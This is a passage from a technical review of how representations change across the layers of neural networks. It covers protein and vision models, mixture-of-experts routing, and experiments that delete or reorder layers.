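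The decline towards the output depends on what the last layers have to produce, as in the fine-tuned speech models. It cannot be a fixed property of deep residual networks, because the architecture was the same before and after fine-tuning.

These results fit poorly with the idea that depth alone orders the stages. If simple properties had to come before complex ones, a local property such as helix structure should be most readable at an earlier layer than the stability or location of the whole protein. Vig and colleagues had earlier reported roughly this progression, from secondary structure in shallow layers to contacts and binding sites in deep ones, but Joeres and colleagues found no fixed order from simple to complex. However, Joeres and colleagues read the properties of single amino acids from each amino acid's own vector and those of whole proteins from an average over all positions,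 and averaging may itself favour certain layers.

Their results also show that ID is not a general guide to which layers are useful. On most of the nine datasets, ID stayed below 10 at most depths, and it grew in the early layers only for two collections of varied proteins. An early peak therefore requires varied input as well as a trained model, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues, who found no such peak when they shuffled text. ID, neighbour changes and variance were not enough to predict the best layer, although the dip in ID may well show which layers capture remote homology.

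Among the 13 protein models, the last-layer decline on whole-protein tasks was milder in ProtGPT2 and the two smaller ProGen2 models than in models with masked training, but the largest ProGen2 declined about as much as the masked ones. A late decline therefore does not require next-token prediction, and training on that objective does not reliably make the decline larger. The models differ in size, data and design, and only four are autoregressive, so the comparison cannot isolate a small effect of the objective.

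*Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) reports that intermediate layers are also useful in encoders for small molecules, although researchers usually default to the final layer.

### Classifiers do not have to rebuild their input

Unlike ESM-2 and iGPT, an image classifier outputs a label such as "goldfish", so it can discard position, lighting and background once they are no longer useful and never has to restore them. If the late rise in ID comes from rebuilding detail, a classifier's ID should not rise late.

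The layer measurements on image models predate the work on transformers. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) studied convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels through small learned filters instead of attention. The intrinsic dimension (ID) rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. This pattern was absent in untrained networks and in networks trained on randomly assigned labels. The ID of the last hidden layer also predicted how accurately a network would classify new images.

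A network can memorise random labels without finding anything that the images in a class have in common, so the absence of the pattern in such networks ties it to learning real structure. The early rise and later fall also cannot depend on attention or on self-supervised training. These classifiers do not show the return to detail. ID in their last hidden layers ranged from 13 to 24, and Valeriani and colleagues note that iGPT's value of about 22 at a relative depth of 0.4 lies within this range. iGPT, a pixel predictor, thus compresses its input about as much by the middle of its network as a classifier does by the end.

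Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, followed the loss of detail directly in three vision transformers that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Two have 12 layers (ViT-S and ViT-B) and one has 24 (ViT-L). At every layer he trained one probe to name the class and another to reconstruct the original image patches. The reconstruction score,

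InfoX = 1 − (MSE − MSE_oracle) / (MSE_null − MSE_oracle),

is 1 when the mean squared error (MSE) matches that of a perfect decoder and 0 when the decoder does no better than outputting zeros.

| Model | Class accuracy, first layer | Class accuracy, last layer | Reconstruction, first layer | Reconstruction, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 3.0% | 78.8% | 0.658 | 0.035 |
| ViT-B | 2.3% | 84.2% | 0.785 | 0.054 |
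| ViT-L | 2.1% | 85.5% | 0.898 | 0.143 |

In all three models, class accuracy rises and the reconstruction score falls at every layer, with no return towards the input like that in ESM-2. Much of the accuracy gain comes late. In ViT-L, accuracy rises from 53 to 82 per cent within four layers near the end. However, the class probe reads only the CLS token, which the model uses for classification. The patches may contain the class information earlier, and the late layers may mainly move it to the CLS token.

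Krishna Kumar reports a "Cliff-Plateau-Climb" pattern in the three models. He measured how similar an image's patch vectors are to one another after subtracting their average, and reports that the similarity drops sharply at the start, stays low for a long stretch and rises in the last few layers. The initial drop occurs before the first transformer layer, when the model adds position information to the patches, so it is not one of the layers' processing stages.

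Krishna Kumar's own figures give clear support for the late climb only in ViT-L, where similarity rises from 0.005 at the middle of the network to 0.111 at the end. In ViT-S it reaches 0.084 in the middle and then falls to 0.012. In ViT-B it never exceeds 0.014, and he counts all 12 layers as plateau. If the average is not subtracted, similarity rises late in all three models.

The adjusted measure is also hard to interpret because it depends on differences in vector length. If 196 patch vectors have equal lengths and sum to zero, their average cosine similarity must be −1/195, or about −0.005. The plateau values of −0.004 and −0.005 are close to this. A clearly positive value requires unequal lengths, as when a few vectors are far longer than the rest. The climb in ViT-L may therefore reflect a few outlying patches more than a general convergence. The two probes are better evidence of what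 the layers do.

### Encoders trained on captions

Captions, like class labels, are training targets with abstract content. In contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, a model learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. A caption describes the image as a whole, so this training rewards a good summary but does little to directly reward tracking which patch belongs to which object.

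Perception Encoder is a family of contrastive image and video encoders from Meta. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of the largest version (50 layers, 1.9 billion parameters) and of models with other training targets. Three of the tasks need spatial detail: tracking objects through a video, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and estimating the distance to each part of a scene.

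| Model | Training | Best layer, tracking | Best layer, segmentation | Best layer, distance | Tracking score, best layer | Tracking score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | captions, contrastive | 17 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| AIMv2-3B | predicting patches and text | 13 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 54.7 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-L | self-supervised, images only | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 58.7 | 58.2 |
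| DINOv2-g | self-supervised, images only | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Perception Encoder | captions, contrastive | 32 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 56.8 | 42.8 |

DINOv2 performs best at or near its last layer on most of these tasks. Its training rewards detailed correspondence between parts of images, which is close to what tracking and segmentation require. But its performance on questions that require reading text in an image peaks in the middle layers and then drops sharply. AIMv2 does well on language tasks but loses nearly half its tracking score by its last layer.

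These results weaken an argument that autoregression causes strong middle layers. Skean and colleagues found an early peak only in the autoregressive AIM, but they tested only classification. On spatial tasks, Bolya and colleagues found early peaks in CLIP and Perception Encoder, neither of which predicts patches in sequence. Classification is close to what caption-trained models learn to do in training, so it was unlikely to reveal an early peak in them.

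In a smaller, 24-layer version of the model, a series of changes to the training recipe raised the best layer's object-detection score by almost ten points, but the last layer's score stopped improving after the first change. Larger batches and a higher learning rate helped the model fit the contrastive objective but did not improve its general features. Bolya and colleagues conclude that the final layers act as a "decoder" that turns general features into a single summary of the image.

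In the 50-layer model, this part begins at layer 33, where attention changes abruptly. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mainly to its surroundings. From layer 33, every patch also attends to a few background patches, which Bolya and colleagues call global tokens. Performance on tracking, which compares patches directly, peaks just before global tokens appear, while performance on segmentation and distance estimation peaks later. Global tokens draw attention from every patch, as attention sinks do. Attention sinks carry little useful information, but the later peaks suggest that global tokens gather some.

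Bolya and colleagues moved the useful features to the end of the network with two further training runs. In one, they removed the encoder's last three layers, connected it to a language model and trained the pair to describe images and answer questions about them. The encoder's last layer then became the best for every category of language task they tested, including locating objects from a description, even though the extra training data had no examples of that task. In the other, they trained the last layer to imitate the original model's layer 41 and to match object outlines produced by a separate segmentation model. The best layer for tracking moved from 32 to 50, and the best tracking score rose from 56.8 to 61.5. As with proteins and speech, further training can move the best layer for a task to the end without changing the basic architecture.

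Outlying patches also occur in image models without attention. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that added extra tokens to visual Mamba to remove outliers from its feature maps. Yang, Wei and colleagues also found that visual Mamba models separate objects from the background less cleanly than attention does, but better than linear attention, a variant without the softmax that needs less compute.

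Yang and colleagues explain the difference by the rank of the matrix through which patches exchange information, but their derivation does not establish Mamba's advantage over linear attention. For patches in different chunks of the sequence, they limit Mamba's rank to at most the state size multiplied by the rank of a matrix of decay factors. In the version they analyse, each decay factor is a single number, so the total decay between two patches factors into one part for the sender and one for the receiver, and the decay matrix has rank 1. With their typical settings, the limit is 64 for both methods. A limit on the rank of one mixing step also does not determine how a model divides its work over depth.

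### Contiguous phases in vision transformers

Another way to look for stages is to ask which layers could replace one another. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared each patch's vector at every pair of layers in vision transformers of different sizes and training objectives. In all of them, the layers fell into a few contiguous groups, with high similarity within groups and lower similarity between them.

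Similar vectors do not prove that the layers perform similar operations. A residual stream changes little when each layer adds only a small amount, whatever that amount does. Jacobs and colleagues therefore tried to replace each group with one layer applied several times:

f_ℓ(x) ≈ B_k^(n_k) ∘ … ∘ B_1^(n_1)(x),

where B_j is one reusable layer, called a block, n_j is how often it runs and k is the number of distinct blocks. They chose the boundaries from the similarity measurements and trained the blocks to reproduce every intermediate representation of the original model, as well as its output.

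| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Two reusable blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three reusable blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Four reusable blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |

Two blocks retain 96 per cent of the original's classification accuracy but only 83 per cent of its segmentation score. Even four blocks do worse on segmentation and distance than DINOv2's smaller ViT-S, which scores 44.6 and 0.600. The differences between layers within a group therefore matter more for spatial detail than for classification. Each block also behaves slightly differently each time it runs, because it receives a learned vector that identifies the layer it is imitating. In a three-block version, adding this vector raised accuracy from 72.7 to 75.2 per cent at an intermediate stage of development.

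A replacement test gives stronger evidence that the groups do different work. When Jacobs and colleagues replaced a layer with another from the same group, accuracy stayed close to its original level, but a layer from a different group made the model collapse. The tolerance for same-group replacements resembles text decoders' tolerance for swapping neighbouring middle layers, even though this model does not predict tokens.

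Reusable blocks reproduced the representations of an untrained vision transformer even better than those of a trained one. Removing the untrained model's residual connections made its representations only slightly harder to reproduce. So a successful approximation with a few blocks is not in itself evidence that training created stages. But training does affect the groups. Randomly skipping layers during training made the layers more alike and easier to approximate, while severe overfitting made the CLS token's representations harder to reproduce.

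The late layers of DINOv2 also resemble, in some ways, those of a language model approaching a prediction. Vectors turn steadily towards their final direction, and the last layers' changes span only about six effective directions. The CLS token turns most sharply near the end, which fits the late rise in class accuracy that Krishna Kumar measured on the same token. But DINOv2 has no vocabulary distribution to narrow, so this is at most an analogue of late sharpening.

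*One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that the approximation still needs several distinct blocks and detailed guidance from the original model. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) uses a stricter design that runs a single block at every depth. Adding steps adds no weights, so an experimenter can vary the number of processing steps without changing the number of distinct layers.

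## Layer measurements on mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single MLP in most or all of its layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small matrix, the router, makes the choice. After the attention step, it gives every expert a score based on the token's residual vector h. The experts with the k highest scores process the token, and the layer adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the stream:

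s = W_r h, g = softmax(s), h_next = h + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h),

where Eᵢ is expert i and the sum runs over the k chosen experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which several studies below use, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and every token passes through eight experts per layer. Some models, including DeepSeek's, also have shared experts that process every token. Because a router can easily settle on a few favourites, developers usually add a load-balancing penalty during training that rewards even use.

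Most MoE models are decoders with the usual objective, attention and residual stream, so all three candidate causes of the stages are still present. An MoE model without stages would therefore count against each cause, but finding stages would not show which cause is responsible. MoE models also allow a new kind of measurement, because the router's choices show which weights each token uses at each depth.

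### What experts do at each depth

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured specialisation in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 16 layers. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of tokens with similar unembedding vectors, then compared the mix of clusters that each expert receives (P) with the average for its layer (Q). Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

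JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where D is the KL divergence. It is zero if the expert receives the same mix as the rest of its layer.

This routing specialisation has two phases, one in the early layers and a stronger one in the middle. Herbst and colleagues then used the logit lens to see which tokens each expert's output promotes. Specialisation measured this way rises sharply in the late layers, to around 0.4, and is highest with 5,000 clusters. Late experts therefore promote narrow groups of tokens more than broad subjects, much like the prediction neurons Lad and colleagues found in the later half of dense decoders. The rise may look steeper than it is, because the logit lens works poorly on early layers.

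An expert can receive a token and still add almost nothing to the residual stream, so Herbst and colleagues chose texts where the weighted size of an expert's output, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(h)‖, was largest. They then had a language model describe the pattern in those texts. One expert in layer 1 responds to pieces of chemical names, such as "amine" in "glutamine". It promotes further word pieces, which is closer to predicting a continuation than to joining the pieces already there (detokenization).

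They describe a loose order from word pieces through syntax and subject knowledge to formatting. Their own examples fit this order poorly. An expert for patents and law is in layer 4 of OLMoE's 16, while one for conjunctions such as "and" is in layer 15 of ERNIE-4.5-21B's 28. Subject and vocabulary are also hard to separate. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced the model, reports that one of the experts most active on books specialises in family terms, which are rarer in scientific papers and code.

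### Languages and subjects

Translations help with this problem because they change the words but keep the meaning. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same passages in English and 12 other languages through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B. Routing for the other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers, and least in the middle layers. Most languages in OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, did not follow this pattern. Neither did the first two layers of Phi-3.5-MoE, whose first layer sends every language to the same few experts.

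The models had the highest reading accuracy in languages whose middle-layer routing was closest to that of English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and reading accuracy was between −0.95 and −0.80 in OLMoE and between −0.60 and −0.40 in GPT-OSS-20B. Subjects showed a weaker, reverse pattern, in which routing for mathematics and medicine differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers.

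Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the division by intervention in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. For each of eight languages, they identified the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that mainly serve that language and blocked the router from selecting them in the early, middle or late layers. They then gave the model mathematics problems in that language.

| Layers with masked experts | Correct answers | Consistency of output language |
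|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Masking language-specific experts in the early layers made the model misread the problems, and accuracy in Swahili fell from 54.8 to 6.8 per cent. Masking them in the late layers often left the reasoning intact but mixed up the language of the answer. In French, language consistency fell from 88.0 to 3.6 per cent while accuracy rose slightly. Masking them in the middle layers had a small effect, but this is weaker evidence because those layers have fewer language-specific experts to mask.

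A second intervention shows that the middle layers' experts do matter. Bandarkar and colleagues identified experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses for mathematics in English and raised their router scores in layers 8 to 35 while the model worked in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent, and Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.4 and 2.6 points. Because they tuned the settings for each model, the size of the gains is less informative than which layers produced them. Extending the change slightly beyond the middle layers made performance worse.

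*RA-MoE* (2026) also found that the choice of middle-layer experts in a DeepSeek model depends more on the task than on the language. The experts for mathematics received 18.4 per cent of the routing weight in English, 18.3 in Chinese and 17.5 in Spanish. That comparison used only problems the model had solved in all three languages, which favours similar routing.

The evidence is less clear on whether subject experts are concentrated in the middle layers. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, places mathematics experts mainly in the middle layers and visual experts in the first and last ones. Bandarkar and colleagues found mathematics and medicine experts spread more evenly across layers. Both studies looked for experts that are more active on mathematics than on ordinary text, but their samples of ordinary text differed.

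### Why reports about the late layers disagree

*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares routing across nine datasets, including mathematics, law, medicine and code. In Qwen3-235B, most subjects use similar experts in the first layer, different ones in the middle and similar ones again in the last. Medicine is separate from the start, with a similarity of about 0.2 to the other subjects. In DeepSeek-R1, similarity between subjects starts above 0.9, falls by the middle layer and is lowest in the last. The paper describes this separation as continuous, but it compares only three layers.

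In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) describe a third pattern, concluding that routing in late layers is diffuse and unconfident. They recorded the routing of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each, while it translated computer code. The gap between the two highest routing weights peaked at about 0.024 near layer 20 and fell to 0.006 by layer 37. Entropy in the late layers reached 5.30 to 5.35, close to the maximum of ln 256 ≈ 5.55. Bandarkar and colleagues, however, found that routing entropy falls with depth in all four models they studied, most steeply for languages other than English.

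Much of this conflict may come from the metric. Bandarkar and colleagues calculated the entropy for each token and then averaged. One can also average the weights over all tokens first and then calculate the entropy, and the two results differ by a term that measures specialisation:

H(average weights) = average of H(weights for one token) + I,

where I, the mutual information, is how much the identity of the token reveals about the choice of expert. Suppose a router always splits a token equally among eight experts, but different tokens go to different experts and every expert is equally busy. The entropy per token is then ln 8 ≈ 2.08, while the entropy of the average is the full 5.55.

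Sharma and colleagues give no formula for their entropy. It must cover more than the eight weights that a token uses, because 5.30 is far above 2.08, the maximum entropy for eight weights. Their references to the "most-routed expert" suggest that they averaged the routing weights over tokens before computing the entropy. If so, the high value means that routing in the late layers is spread evenly across experts overall, though the router could still strongly favor a few experts for each token.

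On that reading, the late layers of Qwen3.6 would have a specialisation score of 0.20 to 0.25, using Wang and colleagues' formula of ln E − H for a layer with E experts. For one of their code datasets, they report 0.15, 0.35 and 0.26 for the first, middle and last layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct. If both studies use natural logarithms, the late layers of Qwen3.6 are not unusual for a Qwen model processing code. An even workload is also consistent with the late rise in OLMoE, because Herbst and colleagues measured the experts' outputs, not how often each expert is used.

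The contrast between Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 needs another explanation, since one study measured both in the same way. From the middle layer to the last, the specialisation score falls in Qwen3-235B on every dataset except the two medical ones, and rises in DeepSeek-R1 on seven of the nine datasets. The models differ in their experts, training data and load balancing. The text may also matter, because Wang and colleagues recorded each model's routing on text that the model itself had generated. On medical questions, the last layer of Qwen3-30B scores 0.82 in the Instruct version and 1.90 in the Thinking version, which has the same architecture but writes out long reasoning before it answers.

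Load balancing is a weaker candidate explanation. Developers normally apply it in every layer, so it does not by itself predict a difference between middle and late layers. It could explain why the average has high entropy, because it pushes average expert use towards equality. Wang and colleagues mention it as a possible influence on routing but did not vary it.

An experiment on image classifiers shows that specialisation in late layers can arise without load balancing. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, took ordinary vision transformers, grouped the activation patterns inside each MLP and turned each group into an expert. Tokens from different image classes spread fairly evenly over the experts in layer 6, but in layer 11 they concentrated on a few experts that depended on the class. The original training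 used no router, so this division must have developed within the ordinary MLPs.

How a trained router works also affects what its experts learn. *Lory* (2024) routes whole segments of text instead of single tokens, and its experts specialise by subject in the middle and upper layers. The paper attributes this specialisation to segment-level routing.

The masking experiments also give different results for the late layers. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the 40 per cent of experts with the smallest weights in the last ten layers, 80 of 100 code translations stayed the same or nearly so. The figure was 64 for the first ten layers and 67 for the twenty in between. The middle region lost twice as many experts as either of the others, so the first ten layers were the most fragile per expert blocked. Yet Chen and colleagues severely disrupted the output language by masking late experts. The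 two results are compatible if late layers contain many dispensable experts and a few that control the form of the output. Damage in late layers also has fewer remaining layers to spread through.

### The residual stream and super experts

Routing can show that different inputs use different weights at some depth, but not how much the representation changes there. If two experts have scores of 2.00 and 2.01, a tiny change in the token's vector can change which one is selected, with little effect on the output if the two compute similar things. Large changes in the vector can also leave the routing unchanged. A router for 128 experts computes 128 weighted sums of the vector, so a vector with 2,048 coordinates can change along at least 1,920 independent directions without altering any score. The numbering of experts is also arbitrary, so expert 5 in one layer has no special relation to expert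 5 in the next.

For the same reason, routing data cannot show an abstraction peak or a compression valley. Wang and colleagues report an "effective rank", but they computed it from a table of how often each layer uses each expert, and with a different formula from the one given earlier. It describes the variety of routing patterns, not the directions the token vectors occupy.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about the residual stream by tracing massive activations to their source. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts, called super experts, produce them, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, and the next-largest value from any expert is 63.5. The residual stream carries the massive activations through nearly all later layers. Mixtral-8x7B has one super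 expert, in layer 1, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, in layers 3 and 4. The super experts are the same in the base and chat versions of each model and across different types of text.

When Su and colleagues removed the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the massive activations disappeared and the attention sinks collapsed. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 89.6 to 42.4 per cent, while removing random experts made almost no difference. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten super experts cut the average score on five reasoning and coding benchmarks from 75.6 to 1.8.

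*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, adds that the router gives sink tokens particularly high scores for super experts, while other tokens' scores are spread more evenly. MoE decoders therefore develop massive activations early and keep them through the middle layers, as many dense decoders do. These activations are the likely cause of the compression valley. Routing averages can easily hide this pattern, because super experts differ from other experts in the size of their output on a few tokens, not in how often the router selects them.

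## Interventions: removing and reordering layers in other architectures

A layer profile shows where a model's representations change, but not which changes its performance depends on. To find out, researchers remove or rearrange the layers of a trained network and measure how much worse it performs. The size of a layer's change only partly predicts this drop. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed components one layer at a time from two small models that combine attention and recurrence. The correlation between the resulting loss of accuracy and how much the layer normally changes the residual stream was 0.55 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.27 in Falcon-H1-0.5B. The loss of accuracy had almost no correlation with how far the removal shifted the logit-lens prediction.

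### Deletion, swapping, repetition and parallel execution

In this section, f_a(h) denotes everything that layer a adds to a residual vector h. If layer b follows layer a, the two normally turn h into h + f_a(h) + f_b(h + f_a(h)). There are four common ways to alter this computation.

| Intervention | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a | h + f_b(h) | whether the model can do without a's contribution |
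| Swap a and b | h + f_b(h) + f_a(h + f_b(h)) | whether their order matters |
| Repeat a in place of b | h + f_a(h) + f_a(h + f_a(h)) | whether a can substitute for b |
| Run a and b in parallel | h + f_a(h) + f_b(h) | whether b depends on a's contribution |

If neither layer's output depends much on the other's, swapping the layers or running them in parallel gives nearly the original sum, whereas deleting layer a removes f_a(h). This would explain why Lad and colleagues found swaps less harmful than deletions.

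Different tests can also identify different layers as dispensable. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) ranked the layers of Qwen3-8B in several ways and deleted one layer based on each ranking. Deleting the layer chosen by a swapping test raised perplexity, a measure of next-token error, by 2.5 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for the layer chosen by CKA. Swapping was also several times safer than substitution as a guide to deletion in this model, but the two did equally well in Llama-3.1-8B.

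### Networks with and without residual connections

Layer-removal experiments predate the transformer. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared two convolutional image classifiers, a 15-layer VGG, in which each layer's output replaces its input, and a 110-layer ResNet with 54 residual blocks. Deleting any one layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. In the ResNet, deleting one block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image grid, where the damage was modest.

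Their explanation starts from writing out three residual blocks in full:

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

At each block, information can go through f or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one block removes half of them. The VGG has a single route, f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))), so any deletion breaks it. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves about one route in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million, apparently by mistake), yet the error stayed around 20 per cent. The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs, even though some swaps put late blocks before early ones.

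The routes are not fully independent. The block f₃ receives a single sum as input, and because the block is non-linear, its output for that sum is not the sum of its outputs for the separate parts. Veit and colleagues therefore say only that the network behaves like an ensemble.

This is the most direct evidence that residual connections cause the tolerance, but the two networks also differ in depth. One deletion removes a fifteenth of the VGG and less than 2 per cent of the ResNet. Vision transformers help separate the two factors, because some are shallow and all have residual connections. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues found that any single block except the first could be removed without much loss of accuracy. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), Viespoli and Nanni deleted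 the block that changed the vectors least from ViT-Base, which has only 12 blocks, and accuracy fell just 7 points from 80.3 per cent. The VGG's collapse therefore can't be explained by its shallowness alone.

Together with the results from decoders, these results suggest a pattern to test, in which the middle layers of every residual network tolerate deletion, the first layer is fragile, and the last layer's fragility varies.

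### Rearranging BERT and Llama 2

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped or reordered progressively longer stretches of middle layers in Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). In both models, benchmark scores fell gradually as more layers were skipped. Running the same layers in reverse or random order lowered scores less than skipping them, so the layers still contribute something useful when their inputs are unusual.

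Replacing the whole stretch with copies of the centre layer was by far the worst change, worse even than skipping the stretch, and scores soon dropped to the level of guessing. So the middle layers are not copies of one another, even though the model can do without several of them. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the layer made successive vectors drift apart, while skipping kept them close to their usual arrangement.

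To run the layers in parallel, Sun and colleagues gave all M layers of the stretch the same input, h, and averaged the outputs. The average is h + (1/M) Σ fᵢ(h), so each layer contributes only 1/M of its usual amount. Feeding the average back through the same layers improved the scores, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to M. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have added the right material. But the extra rounds may just restore the strength lost in averaging, which would explain the proportionality. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports that running layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model in parallel raised perplexity by only 3.1 points.

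Layer order mattered most for school mathematics problems and science questions. In one example, the parallel version of Llama 2 set up the right multiplications for a shopping bill but got the products wrong. Reordering layers hurt Pythia-6.9B more than it hurt Llama 2 or Mistral, although all three are residual decoders.

The results for BERT suggest that a model's middle layers can tolerate removal or reordering even if the model was not trained to predict the next token and does not normalise before each sublayer. These results are less certain than those for Llama 2, because the standard test procedure fine-tunes BERT on each task, and its weights could adapt to the new arrangement. Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with frozen weights and a newly trained output layer. One rearrangement then sometimes scored higher than the intact model, so these tasks are probably not a sensitive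 measure of damage.

### How training changes tolerance in vision transformers

Two vision transformers with the same architecture can respond very differently to deleting blocks. Viespoli and Nanni compared ViT-Base with DeiT-Base, which also has 12 blocks but was trained on fewer images with heavier augmentation. ViT-Base fell to 3.3 per cent accuracy after four deletions, while DeiT-Base tolerated roughly twice as many before it collapsed. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had similarly found that pretraining on more images made vision transformers less tolerant of deletion, perhaps because the models use more of their capacity.

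Deeper models tolerate layer removal better. The 40-block DINOv2 kept 98.4 per cent of its accuracy after losing ten whole blocks. Surprisingly, it kept only 83.7 per cent after losing ten attention sublayers and 89.5 per cent after losing ten MLPs, even though a whole block contains both. The ranking method may have picked different depths in each case, or an MLP may do harm when it runs without the attention step that normally comes before it. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024), ViT-L and a convolutional network called RepLKNet kept about 75 per cent accuracy without a third of their blocks, whereas ViT-B fell almost to zero. RepLKNet's result shows that this tolerance does not require attention, and ViT-B's shows that residual connections do not guarantee much of it.

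Training can also create tolerance to reordering. *LayerShuffle* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2024) ran a vision transformer's layers in random order throughout training. The trained model then worked with its layers in any order, though with moderately lower accuracy. Giving each layer its current position helped only slightly, so a layer can apparently adjust to its place from its input alone.

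### State-space and hybrid models

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed a quarter of the layers from two attention-free models, choosing the layers that least changed the direction of the residual vectors. They report that Mamba-2.8B kept 90 per cent of its average benchmark score and RWKV-7B kept 73 per cent. These averages understate the damage, because both models were already near guessing level on several of the benchmarks, where their scores could not fall much. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25 per cent, Mamba's margin over guessing shrank by about a quarter and RWKV's by nearly two-thirds. Llama 2 7B lost about two-fifths of its margin when a similar share of its layers was removed. Mamba therefore tolerates layer removal at least as well as this transformer, but RWKV tolerates it much less well.

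The version of Mamba matters as well. In *Mamba-Shedder*, Muñoz, Yuan and Jain (2025) repeatedly removed the block whose loss did the least harm. After 14 removals, perplexity rose from 4.2 to 7.5 in Mamba-2.8B, from 4.1 to 11.5 in Mamba2-2.7B, and from 4.0 to 15.8 in the hybrid Zamba2-2.7B. But Mamba2 tolerated the removal of the recurrence alone better than Mamba did. Removing it from 16 of 64 blocks lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points in Mamba2 and 10.1 points in Mamba. A quarter of Mamba2's blocks can apparently function with only their short convolutions and gates. They do not report the depths of the removed blocks, so the results don't show whether the tolerant ones are in the middle.

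Each of the 36 blocks in Falcon-H1-0.5B runs a Mamba-2 path and an attention path side by side. Borobia and colleagues switched off one path at a time in each third of the network.

| Blocks affected | Exam questions, recurrence off | Exam questions, attention off | Mathematics, recurrence off | Mathematics, attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 56.8% | 40% | 40% |
| Early | 25.5% | 27.8% | 2% | 4% |
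| Middle | 45.4% | 44.1% | 28% | 0% |
| Late | 53.8% | 55.3% | 16% | 26% |

On the exam questions (MMLU), removing either path from the early blocks lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing, while removing it from the late blocks had little effect. The mathematics scores follow a different pattern. They fell to zero without attention in the middle blocks, a drop too large to be chance even with only 50 problems per condition. The effect of removing middle layers thus depends on the task and on how many are removed at once.

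In the same study, removing six random layers damaged one hybrid far less than one transformer of similar size. It multiplied the perplexity of the hybrid, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by about 5,400 and that of the transformer, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by about 640,000. But the hybrid's figure is an average of five trials and depends almost entirely on one, in which the removed layers included layer 0 and perplexity rose from 7.6 to 204,370. Perplexity averaged 350 in the other four. If the transformer has an equally critical layer, much of the gap could come from how often the random trials removed that layer.

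### Protein and genome models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) skipped layers in six protein models trained with autoregressive, masked or diffusion objectives. In most of them, skipping early and middle layers changed later computations the most, and skipping late layers changed them little. This contrast grew with model size, except in ProGen3, which uses a mixture of experts. The measure is less informative about the last layers because few layers come after them.

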